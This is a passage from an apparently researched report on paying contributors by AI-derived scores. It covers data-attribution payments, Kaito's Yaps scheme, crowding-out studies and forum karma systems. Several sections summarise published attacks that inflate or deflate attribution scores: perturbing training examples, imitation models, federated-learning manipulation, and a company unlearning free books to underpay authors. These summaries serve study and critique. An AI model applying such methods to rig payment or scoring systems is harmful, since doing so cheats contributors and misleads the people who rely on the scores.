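For the typical artist, the true contribution varied about 0.05 times as much as the noise. Informativeness is therefore 0.05/1.05, or just under 0.05, which gives a royalty rate of 2.4 per cent for an artist with a risk aversion of 2. At most one of the 22 artists had estimates precise enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee. In a second experiment, which used written melodies by 100 artists and the methods LoGra and TRAK, no artist had estimates that precise. Zhang and colleagues estimate that attribution would have to become 25 to 40 times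 more precise to close half the gap to perfect payment.

They also have an argument for fixed fees that does not depend on noise. In their basic model, a platform that only wants to maximise profit should pay a fixed fee however accurate attribution is, because with royalties it would have to compensate artists for the risk of an uncertain income. Royalties make sense only if somebody also wants pay to reflect contribution. A forum that wants to reward useful posts has that aim, but its contributions are harder to measure than a music platform's, because a single post is a far smaller part of a training set than an artist's catalogue and noise would probably hide more of its effect.

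Some proposals pay by rank instead of exact score. For each answer the model gives, the k training examples with the highest estimated contributions earn equal amounts and all others earn nothing. Wang, Deng and colleagues justify this in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) by arguing that estimates are least reliable for small contributions.

Ranking removes the problem of scale but discards information. In Zhang and colleagues' music experiment, the sizes of the scores tracked the artists' true contributions several times more closely than the rankings did. If only the top k texts count, a contributor also gains a lot by moving a text from just outside the top k to just inside.

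### Making a contribution look more influential

Wang and colleagues studied how a contributor could manipulate their score. In their scenario, a developer updates a model regularly, reuses most of the old data, and pays for the 100 training examples that most influenced each test prediction. The attacker can't see the training data, the model's internals or the attribution scores, and makes only small changes to real data because large ones would be easy to spot.

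The Shadow Attack requires knowing what kind of data the developer uses and how the training works. The attacker gathers similar data, adds the examples they plan to sell, and trains imitation models on the mixture. They can then calculate how to change each example to increase its influence on the imitations. If the imitations are close enough to the real model, the changes also increase the examples' influence on the real model. In image classification, the attack raised the attacker's payment to between 206 and 456 per cent of the honest amount. It worked even when the imitations had a different design from the real model.

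The Outlier Attack requires only access to the current model's predictions. The attacker changes an example until the model becomes less confident of the right answer, but leaves the label correct. This tends to make the example's gradient larger and its influence greater. Payments rose to between 185 and 643 per cent of the amount for unaltered examples. In the most successful case, the attacker supplied 100 of 11,000 images and increased their share of the payments from just under 1 per cent to 6.3 per cent. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

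In one of these experiments, which used text, the researchers changed 20 examples for a small model trained on Shakespeare, with TRAK as the attribution method. The attacker's share rose from 0.35 to 0.92 per cent. It is not yet known how well this works against a large model with a varied training set. Exact methods may not be safer than gradient-based ones, since the attacker's payment under Data Shapley also roughly doubled in the Outlier Attack on images.

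*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) describes a similar weakness in another measure, which values examples by how much the model has to memorise them. The paper's most effective attack needs no knowledge of the model's training data.

None of these studies tested attribution scores and quality scores together. A forum that combined them might be harder to manipulate, because influence functions give higher scores to text that the model gave a low probability, so a trick that raises an attribution score could lower a quality score. But Wang and colleagues kept their changes small so that quality filters would not catch them.

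Choe and colleagues try to correct for outliers by dividing each text's influence by a measure of its influence on itself. In the two-parameter example, this means dividing by the length of the post's gradient. The posts that scored 5 and 10 would then both score about 1.58, so lengthening a gradient would no longer raise the score. The correction should therefore weaken the Outlier Attack, but it would also take credit away from a post that is surprising because it contains something new, such as the first report of a bug.

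*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the developer never sees the data. In federated learning, participants such as hospitals keep their records private, train a shared model on them, and send back only the changes to its parameters. A central server combines the changes and calculates how much each participant helped. This arrangement suits hospitals better than it suits a public forum, but it could also let people contribute private messages or drafts.

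Ten participants trained image classifiers in this way, each with pictures of only some categories. The participant with the lowest value then added a few artificial images from the categories it lacked. It adjusted these images so that its changes to the model were normal in size and in the direction training was already going. Across nine combinations of datasets and models, this raised it from tenth place to between second and seventh. A standard filter for suspicious changes caught it at most 2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for picking a participant at random.

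Gao and colleagues say this attack leaves the model's accuracy intact, but the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.4 percentage points to a gain of 7.1. When accuracy rose, the participant may have earned some of the credit by filling a gap in the data. The measurement was clearly wrong in cases where accuracy fell and the participant's value still went up.

### When the company is the manipulator

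The company that pays can manipulate the scores even more easily, because it controls the model. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such a company could reduce what it owes without breaking any rules. This matters in practice because, as the paper notes, commercial attribution firms and the music royalty societies STIM and SOCAN have called for payments based on attribution.

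Zhang and colleagues recommend that somebody other than the contributors compute the scores, since contributors could profit from altering them. Keating and colleagues also take the calculation away from the company. In their set-up, an independent third party holds authentic copies of all the books, examines the model that customers use, and calculates the payments. The company cannot see or query the attribution method, but it still decides how to train its model.

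This attack exploits the same weakness as the Outlier Attack. If the company trains the model more on the authors' books, the model predicts them better and their gradients shrink. If it also makes the model partly unlearn books that are free to use, those books' gradients grow. The attribution method then gives more credit to the free books and less to the authors.

Keating and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. They treated 15 books as requiring payment to their authors and the other five as free. For each of 1,000 points in the generated text, they split the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples. The table shows how much of each dollar went to the authors.

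| Version of the model | Next-token accuracy on authors' text | AI judge recognises the right book | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.681 | 0.674 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| More training on authors' books | 0.605 | 0.824 | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| The same, with mild unlearning of free books | 0.580 | 0.792 | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| The same, with strong unlearning of free books | 0.484 | 0.821 | $0.26 | $0.60 |

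The strongest version of the attack cut the authors' payments by 62.5 per cent under TRAK and 16.7 per cent under LoGra, before rounding to the nearest cent. The worst-hit author lost 88.6 per cent under TRAK. A separate demonstration used a model trained on only two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*. After the attack, the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share of the payment for that text fell from 45 cents to 10 cents.

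Keating and colleagues say that the company gets more value from the authors while paying them less. The evidence for more value comes from the AI judge, which read the generated text and guessed which of the 20 books it most resembled. But the other measure, the model's accuracy in predicting new passages from the authors' books, fell from 0.681 to 0.484, a loss of almost 30 per cent. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised the training passages too closely, which could also make its imitations easier to recognise.

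Few companies would accept such a loss to save on royalties. Under LoGra, the mild version saved nearly as much and lost less accuracy, but even extra training alone reduced accuracy to 0.605. The model had only about 11 million parameters and learned from 20 books, one character at a time. Keating and colleagues say these results do not rule out every form of payment by attribution, and they plan to repeat the tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

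Even an honest developer could end up paying its best sources less if it trains longer on them and the model's gradients shrink for texts it has learned well.

A dishonest company may also be able to manipulate the result without altering its model, because the value in Ghorbani and Zou's formula depends on the test used to measure performance. A company that tests its model on school science will tend to pay people who explain science, and one that tests it on computer code will tend to pay programmers. If the company can choose the test after the contributions have come in, it can calculate what it would have to pay under each test and pick the cheapest. An audit could detect this only if the company had to commit to a test in advance.

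## Do people contribute better material when a score decides their reward?

Payment by attribution has rarely been used outside research, but people have earned money according to how an AI scored their posts. Kaito, a company that sells market research on cryptocurrencies, ran such a scheme on the social network X from December 2024 to January 2026. It scored posts to find out which crypto projects were getting attention and whose opinions were influential. Kaito wasn't choosing training data, but a forum that paid its writers according to their scores would work in much the same way.

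### How Kaito's scheme worked and why it closed

Anyone could link an X account to Kaito and earn points, called Yaps, for posting about cryptocurrency. The scheme had more than 400,000 registrations by February 2025, according to Binance (2025), an exchange that listed Kaito's cryptocurrency token.

*카이토(KAITO)* (2025), a fact sheet from the Korean exchange Coinone, lists what Kaito's algorithm scored: how much a user wrote on relevant topics, the responses from real accounts, with more weight for reputable ones, and how insightful, original and focused the discussion was. Lumiterra, a project with its own Kaito leaderboard, told participants that a post might earn nothing because an LLM had found it unoriginal or because too few reputable accounts had responded. Users could not check the reason because Kaito kept its formula secret. The secrecy was probably meant to make gaming harder,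 as OAK Research's *Kaito (KAITO)* suggests. Kaito said that quality mattered more than quantity, but this is hard to reconcile with a score that rose with the amount people wrote.

Crypto projects gave some of their new tokens to people who had earned Yaps. Kaito also reserved 7.5 per cent of its own billion tokens for creators. That reserve was worth $216 million at the token's peak price in February 2025 and about $44 million on the day the scheme closed. Users could spend Yaps to vote on which projects would get a leaderboard next. One user said projects had offered him up to $2 per Yap for his votes, according to BitPinas' *Crypto's New Money Printer*.

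People were gaming Kaito's score before it had issued a token. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* mentions accounts that claimed to have earned hundreds of Yaps by repeatedly posting the word "reply". Four Pillars' *moneyballing infofi* describes users who posted AI-generated greetings and paid networks of accounts to respond. In YAPE.CLUB's *AI Weapon of Mass Attention*, a project complains that its Kaito campaign produced about 40,000 tweets, most of them recycled and low-effort, and little real use of its product. The project had a reason to complain, because it was promoting an alternative to Kaito.

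On 15 January 2026 X cut off every app that rewarded people for posting. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, who blamed such apps for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". Kaito announced the end of Yaps the same day. Its founder, Yu Hu, said the company had spent a year trying stricter eligibility rules, higher thresholds, extra filters and different incentives, but low quality and spam "largely remained". He partly blamed changes to X's algorithm and rival schemes with lower thresholds or none. Hu's admission is still better evidence than Bier's complaint, because Hu had good reason to say that his filters worked.

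Higher thresholds may have done so little because they didn't change the average payout per post. Suppose a project sets aside $100,000 for the best posts about it, and 100,000 posts compete. With 1,000 winners, each gets $100, so a chatbot's post with an average chance of winning earns $1 on average. If a higher threshold cuts the number of winners to 100, each gets $1,000 and the chatbot's post still earns $1 on average. So a higher threshold discourages spam only if the judge can tell spam from good posts.

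The reported amount of spam may be unreliable. Spirkovski's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* quotes the head of CryptoQuant, a crypto data firm, as saying that bots published 7.75 million crypto posts on 9 January, an increase of 1,224 per cent from what would be about 585,000. He blamed "InfoFi", the industry's name for schemes like Kaito's. The article does not explain how the firm identified bots or which period it used for comparison. Kaito had already been paying people for 13 months, so its scheme alone can hardly explain a thirteenfold jump. Automated replies also continued after the ban, and in July X removed another 42,000 chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

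### Was the AI score to blame?

Kaito's scheme paid people for posting, for being popular and for getting high scores from an LLM. Nobody ran it without the LLM, so its failure cannot show how much harm each part did. Payments and rewards that involve no AI grade give some idea of this.

From July 2023, X paid users according to how many people saw their posts. AI may have influenced which posts people saw, but the payment formula had no quality score. *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles Robby Lefkowitz, who earned just under $80,000 from X with an account about dating in New York. He told Roytburg that "any engagement is good." His biggest post, a screenshot of a woman cancelling a date over politics, drew more than 50 million views. Another attached a stranger's photograph to a dating story he had made up.

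Lefkowitz is only one case, and Roytburg mentions other creators who earned well with less controversy. But X itself called the payments "misaligned" and ended them on 7 September 2026. Their replacement, Original Content Rewards, accepted Lefkowitz on the first day. It requires 500 verified followers and half a million views from paying subscribers in 90 days, and it excludes copied posts, requests for engagement and "potentially harmful" material.

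AI-written posts also spread without payment. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, ran 995,629 LinkedIn posts through a detector that rates how heavily AI has written or edited a text, from 0 to 1. When a post scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts, it received 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. If that pattern held over the whole scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16 per cent more than one written without AI. Most of the difference arose because AI-assisted posts were longer, and longer posts got more response.

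Authors whose use of AI rose clearly during the nine months also posted 10.7 per cent more often in the second half of their posting history, while those whose use barely changed posted 5.7 per cent less often. This does not prove that AI caused the difference, because a job search could lead someone to post more, write longer posts and start using a chatbot. Still, AI-written posts can thrive when likes and comments are the only reward.

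The caption experiment by Almog and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of an AI judge, because only the expected grader differed. People who expected ChatGPT to grade them pasted more, which suggests that an AI judge can lead people to take more shortcuts for the same pay. On X, however, bad posts already earned money and attention before Kaito existed, so its LLM probably contributed to the spam more by failing to stop it than by causing it.

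### Using AI to take rewards away

An AI can also decide who should lose a reward, which is often an easier judgement. In July 2026 Bier announced that X would stop paying users who had solicited engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied. According to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026), he said Grok, X's AI model, had become better at catching them. X would also consider suspending their accounts.

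Bier's statement also covered copied posts. In the part Hutchinson quotes, he attributes their detection to updated models and does not mention Grok. When someone copies text, or adds a watermark or an introduction to another person's video, X now credits the paid views to the original poster. Bier said X had found 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment cycle. He did not say how many of those the system had wrongly identified as copies.

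This kind of check works for copying because a program can compare a post with earlier ones. Someone who copies a post gains nothing by adding headings or making it sound more thoughtful if the system still recognises it. Sending the money to the original author also removes the reason to copy. But two people can make the same joke independently, and only the first is paid under this rule. The rule also doesn't improve original posts, such as Lefkowitz's invented dating story, which was, as far as anyone knows, his own work.

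Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, uses AI to judge whether a streamer suits an advertiser. Its chief executive, Dan Clancy, said on a podcast that Twitch already transcribes streams and now has AI check the transcripts for anything that may not match a brand. Grayson (2026), in *Twitch Is Using AI To Decide Which Streamers Can Make Money*, reports that streamers who don't match can lose advertisements. Clancy described matching streamers to particular brands, so a streamer one advertiser avoids may still suit another.

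This score doesn't measure whether a stream is good, but it could still change what people say. One streamer, LuminusRed, fears that the AI will make her lose advertising because she is a lesbian. She says she earned less when she tested tags such as "lesbian" on her streams. Another, Steven Spohn, avoids swearing and politics when a sponsor is paying and goes back to his usual manner afterwards. If software assesses every stream for advertisers, streamers may start to hold back like this all the time. These worries date from the first days after Clancy's remarks, and nobody has yet measured a change.

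Grayson thinks the advertising system is almost certainly separate from Amazon's AI training, but Amazon trains on Twitch streamers' content by default. A streamer who cleans up her language for advertisers would also give Amazon's models cleaner, less typical speech.

### Does payment spoil the motive to contribute?

AI developers also buy training data directly, on platforms where people label pictures, answer questions or write short texts for a fee. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a customer can reject work and not pay for it. Many customers mix in questions with known answers to catch careless workers, and open their tasks only to people whose past work has a high approval rate. The approval rate is a simple contributor score, and a low one can make a worker ineligible for most of the available jobs.

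These checks have not stopped workers from using chatbots. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 per cent of workers on a summarising task used one. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut that share by about half. The estimate is old, and today's chatbots are better and harder to detect.

*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that checks of this kind treat a symptom. In its account, people on such platforms at first work partly for the money and partly out of interest, but the money gradually displaces the interest, which economists call crowding out. As the work gets worse, the platform pays more and tightens its controls, and workers respond by finishing as fast as they can, often with AI. Santy and colleagues think good data is a by-product of things people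 want to do anyway, such as editing Wikipedia or arguing on Reddit, and would use payment sparingly, as a nudge.

In a 1973 experiment, Lepper and colleagues studied preschool children who already liked drawing. Some children drew for a promised reward, some got a reward as a surprise, and some got nothing. After the rewards stopped, the children who had been promised one spent clearly less of their free time drawing than the others did. Judges also rated the drawings they had made for the reward slightly lower. The surprise reward had no such effect, so the promise must have mattered more than the reward itself.

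Psychologists explain in two ways why rewards can weaken motivation. According to self-perception theory, people infer their motives from what they do. A child who gets prizes for drawing may conclude that she draws for the prizes, and stop when there are none. Self-determination theory holds that people enjoy an activity when it meets three needs: autonomy (a sense of choosing for oneself), competence and connection with others. A promised reward can reduce autonomy by making a freely chosen activity feel required. The theory also holds that a reward can strengthen motivation if people take it as a sign that they are good at something.

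A programmer who sees an AI's score of 8 beside her answer may therefore take it as a sign of skill. But if her rent money also depends on the score, she may feel that the forum is controlling how she writes.

The argument has gaps. Santy and colleagues describe the downward spiral on paid platforms in a position paper but don't measure it. Wikipedia may have better text than Mechanical Turk because it attracts different people and gives them more interesting work, rather than because it doesn't pay them. The strongest result with the children concerns what happened after the rewards ended. A forum that never stopped paying might avoid that loss, but payments can stop suddenly, as they did for Kaito's users.

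Pay also raises effort in many tasks, as Santy and colleagues acknowledge. In 2015, Ho and colleagues tested bonuses for good work on Mechanical Turk and found that they improved quality in tasks where working harder could produce a better result, but not in others. A proofreader can find more mistakes by looking longer, for example, but a bonus won't teach someone to tell two birds apart. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher pay without a test of quality led people to do more work, but not better work.

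### Money tokens against reputation tokens

*To incentivize or not* (Ballandies, 2022) compared payment with reputation in a single experiment. Over four days, 132 people, nearly all students in Zurich, answered questions to give a university library feedback on its services. They could add context to an answer by commenting, rating how important the question was, or rating the answer options.

On the second and third days, some participants could earn tokens. Each answer earned a money token worth 0.20 Swiss francs, and each piece of added context earned a reputation token. A public leaderboard showed who had the most reputation tokens. One group could earn money tokens, one reputation tokens, one both and one neither. Participants who could not earn money tokens received a payment that did not depend on how much they did, so the experiment compared payment per answer with a fixed fee rather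 than with unpaid work.

Ballandies measured accuracy by repeating some questions and checking whether people gave the same answer. The table compares each group with the one that earned no tokens.

| Tokens | Answers on reward days | Added context on reward days | Accuracy over four days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | More | More | No significant difference |
| Money | Many more | No significant difference | Lower |
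| Both | Many more | More on the first day, no significant difference on the second | Lower |

Many of the people who could earn money tokens gave about 150 answers a day, the number at which the payments stopped. Adding money tokens also weakened the effect of reputation tokens. People who could earn both added less context than those who could earn only reputation tokens, and by the second reward day they no longer added significantly more than the group without tokens.

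On the fourth day, when nobody could earn tokens, the money group added less context than the group that had never had tokens. This resembles what happened to the children who had expected a prize. The reputation group showed no such drop.

The experiment does not establish that forums should offer reputation instead of money, because the two tokens rewarded different things. The money token rewarded answers and the reputation token rewarded added context, and each brought more of what it rewarded. A money token for added context might have worked just as well. The reputation group had also added more context than the money group on the first day, before anyone could earn tokens, so part of the later gap may come from who was in each group. The experiment's accuracy measure also counts a person as accurate if they tick the same wrong box twice.

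The accuracy result is the most relevant to AI-assigned scores because neither token rewarded accuracy. Accuracy fell when people earned money for something else, much as substance suffered in the ten-hour example when restyling paid better. Similarly, in earlier studies that Ballandies reviews, payment did not change the accuracy of stock recommendations and made product reviews less helpful.

### When a reward improves contributions

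The best evidence that rewards can motivate volunteers comes from Wikipedia, where editors give each other "barnstars", small pictures that serve as medals. In a 2012 experiment, Restivo and van de Rijt gave barnstars to randomly chosen editors from the most productive 1 per cent. The recipients then did 60 per cent more work than similar editors who received none. Gallus reported in 2017 that symbolic awards also made newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia more likely to keep editing, and the effect lasted for a year.

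Both experiments measured how much people edited or whether they stayed, so they do not show that articles got better. But they are evidence against the idea that every outside reward spoils a hobby. The awards had no cash value. They also came as a surprise, like the harmless prizes in the drawing experiment, and people could not game them because nobody knew how to earn one. A score beside every post is expected, and people can learn how to raise it. Coinone's fact sheet advertises daily Yaps as a more precise feedback loop than likes and comments, which also makes them more useful for learning what the algorithm rewards.

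A forum can't keep its rewards a surprise forever, so a regular reward needs other protection. It has to go to work that improves with effort, as Ho and colleagues found, and the score has to reflect that improvement. A tested database fix can meet both conditions if somebody else runs it. An insightful remark about a cryptocurrency may meet the first, but an LLM reading a short post can judge little besides how it sounds.

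Rewards also seem to fail when anyone can enter and entering takes almost no effort. According to Spirkovski, Kaito's founder, Hu, said after talks with X that a completely open system was no longer viable. In Kaito's next product, brands choose creators who meet set criteria. X's new payments also have an entry requirement. Such limits keep out bots, but they also keep out an unknown programmer with one excellent answer, the kind of person an AI judge was supposed to help discover.

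The effect of a reward also depends on why people contribute in the first place. Mechanical Turk workers who came for the money have little enthusiasm to lose, so a well-designed bonus is mostly a gain. Forum members mostly write without pay, and a payment that fails to improve their posts may also weaken their motivation to write. The size of any such loss is unknown, because none of these experiments gave volunteers an AI's score for posts they would have written anyway.

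## How do AI scores differ from karma and other reputation systems?

Forum members have scored each other's posts since the 1990s. Forums use these votes to decide which posts readers see first, and most also add them up into a reputation score for each member. An AI score tied to reach or privileges would serve the same purposes, but it would come from an AI instead of other members.

### How votes become standing

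Slashdot, a technology news site that began in 1997, limits who can rate comments. Its software picks regular readers in good standing and gives them a few moderation points, which expire after some days. With each point they can move a comment up or down by one, on a scale from −1 to 5, and attach a label such as "Insightful" or "Troll". They can't moderate a discussion in which they comment, and other members review their decisions. Users earn karma when their comments are rated well, and those with enough karma have their new comments start a point higher.

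On Stack Overflow, members gain powers as they earn reputation points. Each upvote on an answer gives its writer 10 points, and a member with 2,000 points can edit other people's posts without approval. A member can reach that total with one answer that gets 200 upvotes or with 200 answers that get one upvote each. Many sites have copied this system. On sites that run Apache Answer, free question-and-answer software, members need 125 points to downvote a post, and each downvote on an answer takes a point from the voter. On the repair site iFixit, members need 20 points to flag a post and 100 to vote on moderators' actions.

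Reddit's karma is roughly a user's upvotes minus downvotes. Many Reddit communities block accounts with too little karma, and in 2023 Reddit also began using it to set payments to writers. Readers could reward a post with "gold", and Neowin reported that Reddit paid writers $0.90 per gold if they had between 100 and 4,999 karma and $1 if they had 5,000 or more. Writers in the higher tier therefore earned 11 per cent more for a post that received the same amount of gold.

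LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, shares its software with the Effective Altruism Forum, and both give some members' votes more weight than others'. On the Effective Altruism Forum, every vote was worth one karma until late 2018. Since then, established members' votes have counted double, and members can cast "strong" votes, whose weight increases with the voter's karma. People who pleased earlier voters therefore gain more say over which later posts do well.

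### Counting only the people a reader trusts

On all these sites, a post has one score for everybody, so anyone who can open enough accounts can change it. EigenTrust, which researchers at Stanford published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, makes a rating count for more if it comes from someone whom trusted people trust. Everyone passes on the trust they hold to the people they have rated well, and the calculation repeats until the numbers settle:

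new trust = (1 − a) × trust received from others + a × starting trust

The starting trust belongs to a few accounts known to be honest, and a is the share that returns to them in each round.

Suppose a is 0.2 and a spammer runs a ring of fake accounts that rate only each other. The spammer tricks Ben, an honest member, into giving one of them 2 per cent of his trust. The ring's total trust, m, settles where m = 0.8 × (m + 0.02 × Ben's trust), which gives 8 per cent of Ben's trust. The number of fake accounts doesn't appear in the equation, so a million of them would hold no more trust in total than ten. If a were 0, the ring would keep all the trust it received and continue to receive more.

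EigenKarma, a prototype that volunteers built for forums, calculates trust separately for each reader. It uses the reader's own upvotes and those of people in her network, and upvotes from outside that network don't count, however many there are. Suppose a reader has given three upvotes to Ana and one to Ben, so her trust in them is 0.75 and 0.25. Half of Ana's upvotes and a fifth of Ben's went to Kim. In a simplified version of the calculation, the reader's trust in Kim is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.425, although she has never read anything by Kim.

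In EigenKarma, a newcomer whom nobody trusts yet stays invisible, however good their first post is. The network also reveals private information, because anyone can open an empty account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusts. EigenKarma was still being tested in a few small communities in early 2023. *Karma Police*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a simpler second ranking that counts only the votes of about 50 chosen members.

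### What goes wrong with votes

Voters influence one another. In an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments a fake first vote (*Social Influence Bias*, 2013). The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. A fake upvote made further upvotes 32 per cent more likely and raised the final score by 25 per cent on average. Because the comments were chosen at random, their quality can't explain the 25 per cent increase. After a fake downvote, other readers corrected the score.

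Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where other users did not offset the downvotes. One random upvote raised a post's final score by 11 per cent on average, and one random downvote lowered a comment's by 37 per cent. The results probably differ from those of the earlier experiment because that site ordered comments by time, while Reddit ranks them by score and by default shows only the top 200. A comment downvoted early on Reddit may therefore not reach the readers who would have corrected its score.

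Some votes are dishonest, such as those from vote rings, in which people or fake accounts vote for each other's posts or for a customer's. Glenski and Weninger's programs cast about 129,000 votes in a few months without Reddit blocking them, but these votes were harder to recognise than a ring's because they favoured no particular writer or subject. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, Reddit now cancels close to two million inauthentic votes a day, but nobody knows how many it misses. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a seller that advertises upvotes at two cents each and estimates that 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. The seller's price list doesn't show how many of the votes survive.

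Honest votes measure popularity as much as quality. As *norms and features for the forum* points out, an upvote can mean that a reader agrees, finds the argument rigorous or feels good after reading. Its author checked 20 high-karma posts and guessed that about 30 per cent of such posts (range 10 to 50 per cent) have significant reasoning problems.

*Karma Police* compared karma with the forum's Decade Review, in which members rated past posts from −9 to 9 by how valuable they had been. The two rankings correlated at 0.47, and more than half of the review's top 150 posts were missing from the top 371 by karma. The correlation is rough because the author assigned every missing post a rank of 1,000, and the review was also a vote by the same community. Still, the comparison shows that members valued different posts in hindsight. An LLM whose grades correlate with karma may therefore be matching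 readers' first impressions.

A good reputation can also protect a bad post from criticism. UCD Smurfit School's *High-status Reddit users go unchallenged when spreading misinformation* reports that users with high karma were less likely to share misinformation, but that when they did, others were less likely to challenge them.

Old posts often have little karma because the forum had fewer readers when they appeared. One member suggested dividing a post's votes by the number of people who had viewed it. A LessWrong developer who could see the view counts opposed making them visible. The developer was confident that views were a poor guide to quality, and expected that authors who could see their view counts would chase views and destroy much of the value of many posts.

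### Scores that software gives to users

Reddit already uses an automated Contributor Quality Score to put every account into one of five tiers, from "Lowest" to "Highest". According to McConnaughey's *Understanding Reddit’s Contributor Quality Score (CQS)*, Reddit has disclosed that the score uses the account's past actions, signals about its network and location, and whether the owner has secured the account, for example by verifying an email address. Reddit keeps the formula secret and does not show people their own tier.

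Since September 2023, moderators of any community have been able to set AutoModerator, Reddit's automatic filter, to hold back or remove posts from accounts in the low tiers. McConnaughey guesses that a low tier also reduces a post's reach in feeds. He runs a company that sells scheduling software to people who promote things on Reddit.

He also cites Reddit's results from a pilot in which communities used the score instead of minimum karma and account age. Moderators' reversals of AutoModerator's decisions fell by 43 percentage points, and daily removals fell by 40 per cent. The drop in reversals suggests that the score blocked fewer innocent people. The drop in removals is ambiguous, because removals fall both when less spam arrives and when a filter misses more of it.

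People can partly get around the secrecy by posting in a community called r/WhatIsMyCQS, where AutoModerator replies with their tier, though McConnaughey can't say how accurate the replies are. The score mostly measures whether an account behaves like a spammer's, so an expert who connects through a network that spammers also use could end up in a low tier even if everything they write is good.

Other sites also score their users but use the scores differently. Through Community Notes, users of X can write and rate notes that correct misleading posts. The program's *Contributor helpfulness scores* explains that people with a good record get more influence, and that new raters must make at least 10 ratings before their ratings may count. Disqus, which supplies comment sections to websites, sorts commenters into three tiers for moderators to see but does not treat comments from the lowest tier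 differently.

Reddit is moving from judging accounts to judging posts. In August 2026 it announced that it would rely less on karma and account age, which it called "invisible barriers" for new users (Stuff, 2026), though these barriers also stop spam. Its new Rules Hub uses LLMs to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rules. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that more than 700 communities have tested it and that moderators choose whether it removes posts or only flags them. According to a newsletter from the design firm ZURB, moderators have complained that it enforces only two of eight rules.

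Rules Hub does not measure quality, since a post can obey every rule and still be useless. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) describes a research prototype that comes closer by helping moderators find good posts to reward. The moderators still make the decision, and only five Reddit moderators took part in the evaluation.

### Votes and AI scores compared

Voters in a karma system can know things that are not in the text. Someone who has tried a suggested database fix can vote it down because it failed, while an LLM judge that only reads the answer can't find that out. Most voters don't test the fix either, but a few who do can be enough to warn the rest.

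Recognition may also mean more when it comes from a person. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,442 Reddit users, most of whom received a small award from either an apparently human account or an obvious bot. The award came with either praise for the user's post or a notice that the post had won a lottery. More users replied to the apparently human account than to the bot. None of the awards led users to post more than those who received no award, and users who won a bot's lottery posted less. That drop could be due to chance, because the study made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

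AI's clearest advantage is with posts that nobody has read. It can grade a newcomer's first answer within seconds and ten years of old posts on one scale. But if a forum displays the grade straight away, the grade may influence readers' votes, as the first vote did in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment. If readers follow the grade, their votes no longer provide an independent check on the AI.

Votes can also influence AI scores. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that quotes users' comments. It strongly favoured already prominent comments and was more likely to pick formal, directive language than accounts of personal experience. Reddit Answers chooses what to quote and doesn't grade quality, but an AI judge shown the votes could similarly repeat the voters' mistakes and add its own stylistic bias.

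Many judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, then n judges are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Suppose, with invented correlations, that 100 people vote on a post and their errors correlate at 0.1 because they see each other's votes and have similar tastes. Their votes count as about 9 independent judgments. If one LLM grades the post 100 times and its errors correlate at 0.9, its grades count as about 1.1 independent judgments. A model does bring the same habits to every grading, on every forum that uses it, so a writer whose style it marks down can't escape by moving to another forum that uses the same model.

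These shared errors also make an attack easier to repeat. At 40 cents a post, buying votes to promote 1,000 posts costs $400, and promoting the next 1,000 costs another $400. A trick that fools an LLM judge may take longer to find, but after that each post needs only a quick rewrite. Bought votes also come from accounts that a forum can trace, whereas a text that exploits the judge may look like any other. However, a forum that discovers the trick can correct the judge and regrade every post at once.

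A writer can keep revising a draft against an AI judge before publishing it, while votes come only after publication. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a tool that already gives Reddit users some feedback on drafts by applying a community's rules as they write. This does less harm than feedback on a quality score, because moderators want posts that follow the rules.

Few forum users explain their votes, and even Slashdot's moderators leave only a one-word label. An LLM can give a paragraph of reasons with every grade, which is an advantage for writers who want to improve. However, those reasons may not be what determined the grade, so a programmer who adds sources in response to the feedback may get the same score again. On a forum, she can ask in the comments what was wrong with her answer, and someone who tried it may tell her that it made their database query slower.

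## When does scoring contributors become social credit?

Karma and Reddit's account tiers matter mostly on the site that assigns them. Other forums, AI companies or employers could also use a contributor score, which invites comparison with China's social credit system. That system is a collection of separate schemes, only some of which resemble a contributor score. It has never included a single score for every citizen that determines whether they can travel, borrow money or get a good job, though it is popularly pictured that way.

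### What China's system consists of

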